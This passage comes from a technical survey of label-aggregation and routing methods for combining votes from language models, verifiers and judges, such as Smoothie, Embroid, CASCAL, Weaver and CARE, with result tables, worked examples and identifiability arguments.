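| Labeled neighbors | 51.0 | 71.7 |
| PairRM | 53.9 | 71.8 |
| Best single model | 52.3 | 73.2 |
| Smoothie, global | 51.3 | 66.5 |
| Smoothie, local | 58.7 | 75.0 |
| Smoothie, local, neighbors from a separate set | 50.7 | 70.9 |

Local scores beat global ones by 7.4 and 8.5 points and also beat the best single model. These results are for models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are far weaker than current models.

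The mixture is an easy test for a local method because its tasks differ so much that almost any embedding will separate them. Regions within a single task, such as the questions on which one model is less accurate, are much harder to find.

But telling the tasks apart can't explain all of Local Smoothie's gain. In the single-task experiments, using 50 labeled examples per task to choose one of the smaller models for each task gives an average of 55.2. The two sets of experiments are roughly comparable for these models, since random choice averages 48.2 in one and 48.7 in the other. Local Smoothie scores higher, at 58.7, so it must also be choosing models well for different inputs within the same task.

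### What a single neighbor measures

Smoothie did best with a neighborhood of one input, and its performance fell steadily as Guha and colleagues increased the neighborhood to 100 inputs. This is odd if the scores measure how reliable a model is in a region, because the models' answers to one input are a very noisy sample. Averaging over ten or twenty similar inputs should improve the estimate before more distant inputs start to make it worse.

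The single neighbor is probably the input itself. The paper's definition excludes the input from its own neighborhood, but according to its appendix, Smoothie with one neighbor is nearly equivalent to an older method that picks the answer most similar to the other answers. This holds only if all the answers are to the same input. In a blog post about Smoothie, Guha and colleagues also use a neighborhood of one when there is only one test input, so there is no other input to use.

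The last row of the table supports this reading. That version takes the 20 nearest neighbors from a separate set of inputs, so the scores depend only on how the models answered similar questions. Most or all of the advantage over global scores disappears with the smaller models, and about half disappears with the larger ones. This version also uses more neighbors and draws them from only 250 inputs per task, which may explain part of the drop.

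A high local score therefore mostly means that a model's answer is close to the other models' answers to the same question. The score works as a vote on that answer, which makes it a good way to pick one, but it is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on similar inputs.

With a single input, the published formula can also produce a negative error estimate. Suppose model 1's answer lies exactly halfway between the other two, with δ₁₂ = δ₁₃ = 1 and δ₂₃ = 4. Its estimated error is then −1, so its score is negative and the most central answer ranks last. Averaging over many inputs makes negative estimates less likely.

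### Embroid: neighbors as extra votes

Embroid starts from one language model that has labeled a whole dataset, for example by deciding whether each clause in a pile of contracts grants audit rights. Guha, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Embroid*, assume that similar texts usually have the same label, so a label that differs from those of its neighbors is suspect. The method has four steps:

1. Embed every text with two or three pretrained models, such as BERT versions trained on legal documents.
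2. In each embedding space, find the k nearest neighbors of the text and average the language model's votes on them, counting yes as +1 and no as −1.
3. Turn the average into a new vote: yes if it is above a threshold, and no if it is below.
4. Treat the original vote and the new votes as separate sources, estimate their accuracies with the triplet method, and combine them into a corrected label.

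The threshold is normally the language model's average vote over the whole dataset, with yes counted as 1 and no as −1. If the model votes yes on 70% of the texts, its average vote is 0.4. A text with six yes and four no votes among its ten neighbors has an average of 0.2, which is below the threshold, so its neighborhood vote is no. This corrects for a model that votes yes too often.

Embroid gives each source a single accuracy for the whole dataset and uses embeddings to adjust the source's vote on each text based on its votes on neighboring texts. Suppose a text has 11 neighbors with the same true label, the threshold is zero, and the language model errs independently on each. If the model is right 60% of the time, as in the weak half of the two-halves dataset, the neighborhood vote is right 75% of the time, so smoothing removes some of the scattered mistakes. But smoothing reinforces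 systematic mistakes: if the model is right only 40% of the time in some region, the neighborhood vote there is right 25% of the time.

Guha and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this. For a text that the language model labeled wrongly, let p be the probability that its vote alone gives the correct label, and β the share of correct votes among the k neighbors. With one prompt and one embedding, the neighborhood vote reduces the uncertainty about the label by at least

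2(1 − p) · ( ½ − e^(−2k(β − ½)²) ).

With k = 10, β = 0.7 and p = 0.25, the reduction is at least 0.076 nats, or 0.11 bits. With β = 0.6, the bound guarantees no reduction until k reaches 35, and neighbors that far away may no longer share the label. The argument requires β to be above one half, so it doesn't apply in regions where the model is usually wrong.

### Ninety-five tasks

Guha and colleagues tested Embroid on 95 yes-or-no tasks with legal, scientific and general texts, using three prompts per task. To save money, they ran the two largest models on only 12 of the tasks. Embroid improved on the original labels in 72% to 91% of trials, depending on the language model. It raised F1 by an average of 4.9 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.6 points for OPT, a much smaller model.

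The next table compares it with methods that combine the answers to three prompts. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for yes and no.

| Language model | Majority vote | Triplet method | Liger | Embroid, one prompt | Embroid, three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Jumbo | 47.4 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 60.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 82.5 | 83.9 | 86.0 |
| Bloom | 54.6 | 54.3 | 55.8 | 64.7 | 69.1 |
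| OPT | 46.1 | 46.3 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-JT | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 75.1 | 79.0 |

Embroid with one prompt beats a majority vote over three prompts. Part of the gain for the weakest models probably comes from the threshold. All the tasks have equal numbers of yes and no labels, so coin flips would score about 50. OPT's majority vote scores below that, which suggests that the model gave the same answer too often. But Embroid also helps when prompts are already good. It improved 89% of the tasks where GPT-JT's original F1 was above 80, by 4.1 points on average.

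Because a language model votes on every text, Liger has no missing votes to fill in, and it differs from the triplet method only in estimating a separate accuracy for each cluster. Over the five language models, Liger averages 60.6 and the triplet method 60.7. Estimating separate accuracies therefore gained nothing here, while using the neighbors' votes gained a lot. However, the three sources were the same language model with different prompts, so they may well have been accurate and inaccurate on the same kinds of text.

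Embroid helps more when the embeddings are smoother, but the correlation across tasks is only 0.39. Specialized embeddings beat general ones on 77% of the legal tasks and 92% of the scientific ones. Embroid also improves results when the prompting is better. On ten tasks, GPT-3.5 scored 76.3 with a basic prompt, 80.1 with step-by-step reasoning, 81.9 with Embroid, and 85.4 with both step-by-step reasoning and Embroid.

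*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a related idea without separate embeddings. Its method searches for a set of labels in which the language model can predict each label from all the others. Giving every input the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so the method adds checks for logical consistency between labels.

### Label-free routing with newer models

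*The Capability Frontier* (2026) still lists Smoothie as a routing option for settings without labels. In *Routing with Generated Data*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Smoothie on 12 newer models and proposed a successor, CASCAL, which does estimate quality by region. For each question, CASCAL scores a model by how many models gave the same answer and with what confidence. It clusters the questions within each subject and ranks the models in each cluster by their average score. It sends each new question to the top-ranked models in the nearest cluster.

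The next table shows accuracy averaged over four sets of difficult questions. Each router learned from real questions and sent each new question to a single model. The larger models have 27 to 120 billion parameters, and the smaller ones have 7 to 9 billion.

| Method | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 57.3 | 37.7 |
| Smoothie | 57.1 | 43.4 |
| CASCAL | 62.2 | 46.6 |
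| CASCAL with true labels | 65.7 | 49.7 |
| Best model for each question set | 65.1 | 49.9 |

With the larger models, Smoothie does no better than picking a model at random. Niu and colleagues used the version that takes its neighbors from a separate set, which was the weaker one in the original experiments. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, so embeddings of the answers may reflect writing style more than the choice.

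CASCAL is clearly better than Smoothie, but scoring models by agreement can underrate the most accurate one, because its score drops when it is right and most of the others share a wrong answer. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, Llama 3.3 is right 92.7% of the time and the next best model 81.4%. With true labels, CASCAL reaches 92.7% by sending every question to a model that does as well as Llama. Without labels it reaches 85.7%, a gain of about half of Llama's lead over the models' average of 79.5%. Smoothie reaches 78.0%, below that average.

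The last two rows also show that the regions add little. Even with true labels, choosing a model for each cluster is only 0.6 points better than choosing one for each question set among the larger models, and 0.2 points worse among the smaller ones. The models do differ from question to question, since at least one of the six larger models is right 83.0% of the time. But some of those correct answers are lucky guesses, and clusters of similar questions capture very little of the rest.

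A router that learns from bad labels can do worse than one that uses no labels. When a small language model wrote both the practice questions and their answers, accuracy with the larger models fell from 65.6% to 57.1% for LLMRank, a router that learns from the answers. CASCAL ignores the answers, and its accuracy when combining the top three models fell only from 63.6% to 61.1%.

Other recent work predicts when a cheap model's answer is good enough. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), the routing signal comes from a second model that reads the answer in a single pass, without writing its own. The paper recommends trained routers wherever people can collect labels. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict when a weak and a strong model will disagree, and uses it to choose which questions to pass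 to the strong one. As in Socratic learning, this method misses mistakes that both models share. This hardly matters for routing, because passing those questions on wouldn't help, but it makes a low predicted disagreement weak evidence that the answer is correct.

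## Weak verifiers and judges of AI outputs: Weaver and CARE

Smoothie and CASCAL score an answer by how closely it matches other models' answers. Another approach is to ask other models whether the answer is correct. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines many such checks. A language model writes 100 responses to each query, 33 verifiers score every response, and Weaver picks the response most likely to be correct. The verifiers are reward models, which give each response a numerical quality score, and language-model judges, which reason about a response and then accept or reject it.

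### Two error rates per verifier

Weaver gives each verifier two accuracies. The true positive rate t is the share of correct responses it accepts, and the true negative rate n is the share of wrong responses it rejects. A lenient verifier might have t = 90% and n = 60%. The odds that a response is correct then rise by a factor of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 if the verifier accepts it and fall by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6 if the verifier rejects it. A single accuracy of 75% would change the odds by a factor of 3 either way.

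If π is the share of all responses that are correct, and verifiers err independently once the truth is known, then

Pr(i and j both accept) = π tᵢtⱼ + (1 − π)(1 − nᵢ)(1 − nⱼ),

Pr(i accepts) = π tᵢ + (1 − π)(1 − nᵢ).

The left-hand sides of the equations come from the verifiers' votes. Weaver searches for the rates that best fit all the equations, using a method from MeTaL, and then scores each response by Bayes' rule.

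The equations need π, which Weaver estimates from gold labels for 1% of the queries, or 5 to 10 queries per dataset. One right answer is enough to grade all 100 responses to a query, but those responses tend to be right or wrong together. Given the published spread of difficulty among MATH500's math questions, an estimate of π from five queries would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

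### From scores to votes

Reward models use different scales, so Weaver first rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then uses the gold labels to choose a threshold above which a score counts as acceptance. Weaver picked a correct response 79.0% of the time with a fixed threshold of 0.5, and 87.5% of the time with thresholds chosen using the gold labels.

Weaver also drops verifiers that accept or reject almost everything. If between 20% and 80% of the responses are correct, it keeps only verifiers whose acceptance rate is in that range too. In an ablation, dropping both kinds of extreme verifier raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%. Nearly all of this gain came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%. The filter would still keep a verifier that accepts half the responses, even if those are the incorrect ones.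 Saad-Falcon and colleagues had already excluded reward models that ranked responses no better than chance on the benchmarks' training sets, a step that requires more labels.

### What Weaver gains

The table shows how often each method picked a correct response, averaged over MATH500, GPQA and two sets of exam questions. Llama models with 70 or 8 billion parameters generated the responses, and the verifiers used for the smaller model's responses were also small.

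| Method | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 68.4 | 47.2 |
| Most common answer | 72.2 | 57.2 |
| Top reward model on a public leaderboard | 72.7 | 55.7 |
| Average of the top ten reward models | 69.1 | 53.9 |
| Weaver | 87.7 | 70.0 |
| Perfect choice | 91.9 | 97.4 |

With the larger model, Weaver scores slightly higher than o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025 that scores 86.7%. The comparison with the top ten reward models overstates what the weights contribute, because Weaver also uses other verifiers. Weaver leads an unweighted average of the same verifiers by 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the dataset. Weighting without gold labels seems worthwhile when only 1% of the labels are available, since a logistic regression trained on that 1% averaged 66.2% on three of the datasets, compared with 85.2% for Weaver.

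### Separate rates for easy and hard queries

Weaver uses the same rates for every query, although most verifiers do better on easy ones. In an appendix, Saad-Falcon and colleagues divided each dataset into up to five equal clusters by difficulty, then fitted a separate Weaver model and searched for the best threshold in each. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.7% with the larger model and from 70.0% to 74.8% with the smaller one. Giving every reward model its own threshold raised these figures to 89.0% and 77.0%.

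These gains require labels. Query difficulty was measured by the true ratio of correct to incorrect responses, which requires gold labels for every query. The threshold search also used a labeled development set.

The gains may not come from the clusters either. In another test with the larger model, the researchers fixed the threshold before clustering, and average accuracy fell steadily from 85.8% with one cluster to 79.3% with five. They write that more clusters help the smaller model, but they give results by number of clusters only for the larger one. Most of the loss probably comes from the hard clusters. On 61% of the MATH500 queries, more than 90% of the larger model's responses are correct, so a response picked at random would rarely be wrong. On hard queries, fewer verifiers may beat chance, and the estimates work only if most of them do.

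Weaver's test of varying accuracy is in one way cleaner than Liger's. Liger's clusters could help just because their class balances differ. Weaver compares only responses to the same query, which all share one class balance, so a better prior can't directly change which response it selects.

One way to estimate difficulty without labels might be to count the different answers among the 100 responses. For the larger model, this count's rank correlation with the true ratio was −0.84 on MATH500 but only −0.09 on GPQA, the hardest of the four datasets. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did not test clusters based on this count.

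### What changes with difficulty

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how verifiers' two error rates depend on problem difficulty. They had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems in math, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions. They rated each problem's difficulty by the average share of correct solutions over 64 attempts by each model.

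The verifiers' true positive rate rose steadily as problems got easier, while their true negative rate showed no clear trend. Verifiers thus reject correct solutions more often on hard problems. Suppose a verifier rejects 70% of wrong solutions at every difficulty but accepts 90% of correct ones on easy problems and 60% on hard ones. An acceptance then triples the odds that a solution is correct on easy problems and doubles them on hard ones. A rejection divides those odds by 7 on easy problems but by only 1.75 on hard ones, so difficulty affects the evidence from a rejection more than the evidence from an acceptance.

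The true negative rate depended instead on which model wrote the solution, because stronger models made mistakes that were harder to spot. Difficulty is hidden, but people usually know which model wrote an answer, so they could fit a label model with separate rates for each one. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty with true labels in their main analysis, and they report that the trends also hold with an estimate that needs no labels.

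With enough human labels, a model can predict a judge's reliability on each item. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, used ten language models to score summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. For each judge, they trained a classifier to predict whether its score would fall close to a human expert's, using features of the text such as length, readability and topic. For each item, their system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighting each in proportion to that reliability. If two judges give 5 and 3 points and have predicted reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the weighted average is 4.5.

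These juries agreed with human rankings better than any single judge or fixed jury did. In ablations on two tasks, juries of about five to eight judges worked best. But people can't compare predicted reliability between judges as if it were accuracy, because the researchers tuned what counts as "close" separately for each judge, and a looser standard makes a judge look more reliable. The researchers also trained on 60% of the human-scored data and tuned on another 20%, so the method suits organizations that already have many expert ratings.

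*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) instead checks a single judge on its own. It uses a model from educational testing and treats the original prompt, a version with typos and a paraphrase as different test questions about the same hidden quality. This measures whether the judge is consistent, but a consistent judge may still be wrong.

### Errors with a common cause

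Better weights can't fix mistakes that all judges share. In Kohli's experiments, Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the nine real judges and nine independent ones, even with access to gold labels. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* models the dependence between individual judges. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for hidden causes of that dependence, which they call confounders, such as a preference for long answers.

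A simple version of the idea writes the score of judge i as

scoreᵢ = aᵢ · quality + bᵢ · length + noise.

If quality and length are independent and each has variance 1, the covariance of two judges' scores is aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ. The triplet method treats all of it as aᵢaⱼ. Suppose three judges each have a = 0.6, and b is 0.5 for the first two and 0 for the third. The covariance is 0.61 for the first two judges and 0.36 for the other pairs. The triplet formula estimates a as 0.78 for each of the judges that favor long answers and 0.46 for the one that doesn't, so the biased judges look better than the unbiased one, as with shared errors in Smoothie.

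CARE has two versions. CARE-SVD, for numerical scores, starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, where an entry is zero if two judges' scores are unrelated given all the other scores. It splits this matrix into S − L, where S has few nonzero entries and captures direct links between judges, and L has low rank and captures the influence of a few hidden factors. CARE-SVD treats the strongest factor in L as quality and weights each judge according to its link to that factor.

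### Telling quality from length

Covariances alone can't identify the factors, because different mixtures of quality and length produce the same L. Zhao and colleagues prove that CARE-SVD can recover each judge's links if the hidden factors are independent and differ in strength, and if the judges' links to different factors are orthogonal. Orthogonal means that if you multiply each judge's link to quality by its link to length, the products sum to zero across the judges.

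This assumption excludes the most natural case, in which good judges respond to quality and some also favor long answers. The products are then all zero or positive, so their sum can be zero only if no judge responds to both. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real data often violate the assumption. They prove that small violations cause small errors, and they adjust the weights by subtracting the other factors.

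Even when the method finds the right factors, it still has to identify which one represents quality. Choosing the strongest factor works if quality affects the judges' scores more than anything else does. On the four scoring datasets where CARE-SVD found several factors, the strongest one matched human ratings best. In a simulation where a confounder dominated the judges' scores, CARE-SVD did no better than chance. A few human ratings can show which factor to choose.

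CARE-Tensor, which handles yes-or-no labels and preferences, avoids the orthogonality assumption by sorting the judges into three groups that should be independent once both quality and the confounder are known. It then breaks the average products of scores from the three groups into four parts, one for each combination of good or bad quality with the confounder present or absent. This decomposition is unique under certain conditions, but it requires three such groups, which judges with overlapping training data may not form.

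In a test with a known bias, Zhao and colleagues used a panel of language models and human raters, plus a program that scores answers by length. CARE-SVD found a second factor with a loading of 0.74 for this program, 0.60 for one small language model and less than 0.1 for both humans. The humans' loadings on the supposed quality factor were 0.34, compared with 0.80 for the highest-loading language model. Individual human ratings are noisy, which could explain their low loadings, but the quality factor may also partly reflect tastes that language models share.

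### CARE's results

CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on each of six datasets with numerical ratings. The paper's headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. The reduction on that dataset is 9% relative to a simple average of the scores.

Removing confounders cannot explain all of the gains. On FeedbackQA, a set of rated answers to questions, CARE-SVD found only one sizable factor, but its error was 8% lower than the next best method's.

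The next table shows accuracy on yes-or-no and preference tasks. MACE and GLAD are older crowdsourcing models. MACE estimates how often each source guesses. GLAD gives each item a difficulty and each source an ability, so a source's accuracy varies from item to item.

| Dataset | Simple average | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
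| CivilComments | 69.0 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better answer | 72.6 | 55.1 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer answer | 71.7 | 54.8 | 67.1 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Stanford preferences | 63.4 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summaries | 68.3 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 69.5 | 81.4 |
| Average | 66.7 | 61.6 | 65.6 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.2 |

CARE-Tensor beats the simple average on all six datasets, but CARE-SVD loses to it on three. The estimation uses no gold labels, but to tune both versions, Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each dataset as a labeled validation set, or 750 labels for a dataset of 5,000 examples.

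CARE-Tensor also resisted some answers designed to fool judges. When the whole answer was the phrase "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it 67% of the time and CARE-Tensor never did. But every answer in this test was wrong, so a method that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

### Varying accuracy or a shared bias

GLAD is the only method in the table that models difficulty without modeling confounders. It averages 4.0 points higher than Dawid-Skene but 6.6 points lower than CARE-Tensor. A shared bias may matter more than difficulty on these tasks, although the methods also differ in other ways.

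Difficulty makes judges less informative, so their votes should count for less. A bias instead pushes their scores in a known direction, so part of the score should be subtracted. CARE-SVD does this subtraction with the same weights for every item, so it can't represent a judge that is reliable only on easy questions. Fitting separate rates for each level of difficulty can represent such a judge, but it counts shared errors on hard queries as accuracy.

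A bias can also make a judge's accuracy vary with the input. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct long answers and 50% of wrong ones, but 75% of correct short answers and 15% of wrong ones. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that a long answer is correct by 1.9, and the odds that a short answer is correct by 5. Because length is easy to measure, a label model could estimate separate rates for long and short answers, with a few gold labels to set the class balance in each group. CARE is more useful when the cause of the bias is unknown or can't be seen in the text.

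CARE-Tensor can in principle represent both problems, because its confounder can be anything that divides the items in two. With enough judges, the confounder could be which half of the two-halves dataset a comment belongs to, although CARE-Tensor, like EBCC, would have to infer the half without using the comment's text.

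## What the methods share and where they differ

Each method lets a source's influence vary with the input or tries to separate what sources share, but the methods define regions differently and learn from different evidence. The gold-label column below includes labels used for tuning and early stopping.

| Method | How it defines regions | What it learns from | Gold labels | What it estimates for each source |
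|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic learning | Yes-or-no features of the input | Disagreement between label model and end model, then agreement among votes | Development set, to choose the number of features | Probability of being right |
| Slice-based learning | Slicing functions | Training labels | True labels for training in most experiments | Nothing |
| Source bias mitigation | Known groups | Agreement within each group | None for the accuracies | Probability of being right |
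| ImplyLoss | Neural network | Gold labels, exemplars, agreement with a classifier | 68 to 200 for training, often more for validation | Probability that a rule applies |
| ASTRA | Neural network | Gold labels, agreement on unlabeled inputs | 68 to 1,842 for training, plus validation | Weight from 0 to 1, with no fixed total |
| WeaSEL | Neural network | Agreement with the end model | 250 to 2,811 for tuning and early stopping | Relative weight |
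| Sparse-CHMM | Each sentence | Votes and the order of labels | None for training | Reliability score, partly relative |
| Liger | Clusters of embeddings | Agreement within each cluster | 50 to 9,479 for class balances and tuning | Probability of being right |
| FABLE | Overlapping groups predicted from features | Votes and features together | None | Probability of each vote, held near certainty by the prior |
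| Smoothie, local | Nearest neighbors | Distances between answers | None for the scores | Estimated error, used for ranking |
| Embroid | Nearest neighbors | Votes on neighboring inputs | None for the accuracies | One probability for the whole dataset |
| CASCAL | Clusters of questions | Agreement among answers | None for the scores | Score for ranking |
| Weaver with clusters | Levels of difficulty | Agreement among verifiers | Every query, to measure difficulty | Two probabilities |
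| CARE | Hidden factors, not regions | Correlations among judges' scores | 15% of each dataset for validation | Weight, or probabilities for each hidden state |

The last column matters for deciding where to trust a source. Readers can check a probability against gold labels, since about 80% of the votes with an estimated accuracy of 80% should be right. They can't check a relative weight this way, because it isn't an estimate of how often the votes are right.

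Descriptions of the methods can also leave out labeled data that the gold-label column includes. The survey by Zhang and colleagues lists a labeled set as an extra input for ASTRA but not for WeaSEL. This is accurate for training, but WeaSEL does use labeled sets for validation.

### When every source is usually wrong

Suppose three independent sources are each right 25% of the time in a region where spam and ham are equally common. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the inputs. Sources that are right 75% of the time agree equally often, so the triplet method estimates an accuracy of 75%. When all three vote spam, the label model computes odds of 3³ = 27 to 1 that the input is spam, or 96%. The true odds are 1 to 27, or less than 4%.

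Adding more sources doesn't help determine whether the votes in the region are right 25% or 75% of the time. Swapping the true label of every input there would change the accuracy from 25% to 75%, but every pattern of votes would be exactly as common as before.

Knowing the class balance can help recover the sign of a source's accuracy if the classes are unequal. On the scale from −1 to 1, a source's average vote is its accuracy a times the average label. If 80% of the region is spam, the average label is 0.6. Sources that are right 25% of the time vote spam on 35% of the inputs, so their average vote is −0.3 and a = −0.3/0.6 = −0.5, which has the correct sign. Liger assumes that the class balance of each cluster is known, but it can't recover the sign this way because its accuracy formula uses only products of votes.

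A few gold labels are more dependable. Someone could check five random inputs from the region where all three sources agree. If the sources are each right 75% of the time, the chance that at least three of the five shared votes are wrong is less than 1 in 2,000.

### Better than chance, on average or everywhere

The original triplet method assumes that sources are better than chance on average over the whole dataset. A source that is right 90% of the time on nine tenths of the inputs and 25% of the time on the rest easily meets this condition, since it is right 83.5% of the time overall. A method that estimates accuracy by region must also get the sign right in the last tenth, meaning whether the source is better or worse than chance there. With ten regions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose the signs, and without class balances or gold labels all of them fit the votes equally well.

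Chen and colleagues go further and assume that every source beats chance in every cluster, which is stricter than necessary. If one of three sources is worse than chance in a cluster, its products with the other two are negative, so the votes show that it conflicts with them. Liger's formula discards these signs by taking absolute values. A method that kept them would only have to assume that the sources beat chance on average in each cluster.

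The assumption is also harder to satisfy in smaller regions. A keyword rule always gives the same vote on the same text, so on a text with a definite label it is either always right or never right. In a region with only one input, any mistake violates the assumption.

### When sources copy one another

Sources that always copy one another look perfect to the triplet method, even if they are guessing.

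Partial copying also causes large errors. Suppose three sources are each right 60% of the time. On half the inputs all three cast one shared vote, and on the rest they err independently. The expected product of any two sources' votes, coded as ±1, is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.04 = 0.52, so the formula gives each source an accuracy of 86%. When all three agree, the label model gives their vote a 99.6% probability of being right, but it is right only 64% of the time.

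Three sources give no way to detect this, because three accuracies can fit the three products exactly. A fourth source adds a check. If all the sources err independently, then

E[λ₁λ₂] · E[λ₃λ₄] = E[λ₁λ₃] · E[λ₂λ₄],

since both sides equal a₁a₂a₃a₄. If only sources 1 and 2 copy each other, the left side is too large. But if all four copy one another to the same degree, every product is equal and the check passes. Agreement can therefore reveal a clique within a panel more easily than a mistake that the whole panel shares.

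### What several votes per input can identify

A model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of votes. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) show in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* that one vote per input generally isn't enough to identify error rates that depend on the input. Suppose annotators label an input positive 70% of the time. The input might be positive with certainty, with annotators wrong 30% of the time. The same 70% would result if the input had a 70% chance of being positive and annotators were wrong 10% of the time when it was positive and 23.3% of the time when it was negative.

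Three votes per input are necessary and sufficient to identify the error rates, provided that the votes are independent given the input and its label, have the same error rates, and are informative. With two classes, each input has three unknowns: the probability that it is positive and the error rate for each class. One vote gives one measurable quantity, the chance of a positive vote. A second vote adds the chance that both are positive, and a third adds the chance that all three are. *InstanT* (2023) repeats the proof that two votes are not enough.

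The theorem is of limited help in practice because it assumes the exact distribution of votes on an input is known, and three observed votes are only one draw from that distribution. A label model has to estimate the distribution from similar inputs, so it needs some form of the smoothness that Liger assumes. The result also holds only up to swapping the labels, and because it applies to each input separately, the sign problem returns at every input.

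Sources with fixed error rates can differ in accuracy. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the Dawid-Skene model is identifiable if three annotators label enough of the same data and have non-singular confusion matrices. With two classes, non-singular means that the true label affects how often the annotator votes for each class. Working with three annotators at a time also keeps the data requirements manageable, whereas estimating the joint distribution for M annotators and K classes takes on the order of Kᴹ inputs, which is over a million for ten annotators and four classes. If the regions are known, the identifiability result applies within each of them, with one possible label swap per region.

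*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) gives a higher requirement of at least 2C − 1 votes per input for C classes, which is three for two classes but seven for four. The result probably differs from Liu and colleagues' because they require votes to be informative, which excludes cases where the error pattern for one class is a mixture of the patterns for others.

### Detecting rare exceptions

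Another option is to assume that a source's accuracy is the same on most inputs. *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers* (Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu, 2024) gives each annotator one confusion matrix for most inputs and allows a small number of outliers where error rates differ. The paper shows that outliers cannot be detected with only one annotator, because a flexible enough classifier can fit every label without treating any input as an outlier.

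With several annotators, the usual confusion matrices restrict which combinations of vote probabilities can occur. Suppose three annotators are normally right 90% of the time. Each votes spam with probability 90% on a comment that is certainly spam, and with probability 50% on one that is equally likely to be spam or ham. The three probabilities are equal on any comment where the annotators have their usual accuracy. If one annotator's accuracy falls to 60% on a comment that is certainly spam, the probabilities are 60%, 90% and 90%, which marks the comment as an outlier.

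But if all three fall to 60%, the comment looks like a normal one with a 62.5% chance of being spam. This happens in the weak half of the two-halves dataset. The rate of agreement could distinguish the two explanations, since two annotators would agree on 82% of ambiguous comments and 52% of difficult ones. The method's training loss scores each annotator's votes separately, so it doesn't use this difference.

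Nguyen and colleagues prove that their method finds all the outliers with high probability, given enough labels and several conditions:

- The outliers' vote probabilities don't fit the pattern of normal inputs.
- Outliers make up at most half the data, and their number is known.
- Each class has an annotator who almost never confuses it with another class.
- Each class has an input that almost certainly belongs to it.

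If the number of outliers is overestimated, the method still finds them but also discards some normal inputs. A second theorem replaces the last two conditions with a weaker one about how varied the normal inputs are, but it requires the number of labels to grow without limit. In both versions, the method identifies the inputs where the usual error rates do not hold, which is enough to decide which inputs to send to a person, but it does not estimate the error rates on those inputs.

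### How much varying accuracy adds

Most papers compare complete systems, which differ in many ways. The next table lists the comparisons that come closest to changing only whether a source's accuracy or weight varies with the input. Changes in performance are in points of accuracy or F1.

| Method | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic learning | Accuracies with and without added features | +0.9 to +3.3 |
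| WeaSEL | Weights with and without the input's features | Usually up to +1.2 |
| Boecking and colleagues' image model | Weights per image or per source | +1.8 on average |
| Pukdee and colleagues' graph method | Weights that vary or stay fixed | −0.6 on average |
| Liger, original tasks | Clusters added to copied votes | +1.1 on average |
| Liger, three prompts per language model | Clusters or none | −0.1 on average |
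| FABLE | With features, or EBCC without them | +7.1 on average |
| Smoothie, separate neighbors | Local or global scores | −0.6 (smaller models), +4.4 (larger) |
| CASCAL, true labels | Best model per cluster or per question set | −0.2 (smaller models), +0.6 (larger) |
| Weaver, fixed thresholds | Five difficulty clusters or one | −6.5 on average |

ImplyLoss, ASTRA, Sparse-CHMM and source bias mitigation have no comparable test. Slice-based learning and Embroid don't estimate accuracies that vary with the input, and neither does CARE, which models shared biases instead.

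FABLE's gain is the largest, but it falls to 2.9 points without the two datasets on which EBCC failed. FABLE's strong prior may explain some of the remaining gain. Liger's gain may come from separate class balances. Apart from FABLE and Weaver, the changes range from −0.6 to +4.4 points, and several are close to zero.

Accuracy and F1 can understate the benefit of letting a source's accuracy vary with the input, because they depend only on which label is more probable. In the two-halves dataset, for example, using the correct source accuracies would improve the probabilities without changing which label is more probable. A score that measures the error in the probabilities, such as log-loss, would detect that improvement.

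### What benchmarks found about label models

In the FABLE paper's comparison on eleven datasets from WRENCH (2021), Zhang and colleagues also tested older label models. These are the averages for the methods that use only votes:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.6 |
| Dawid-Skene | 65.1 |
| Data programming | 64.3 |
| MeTaL | 61.6 |
| EBCC | 61.5 |
| Triplet method | 59.4 |
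| One matrix per source (iBCC) | 54.5 |

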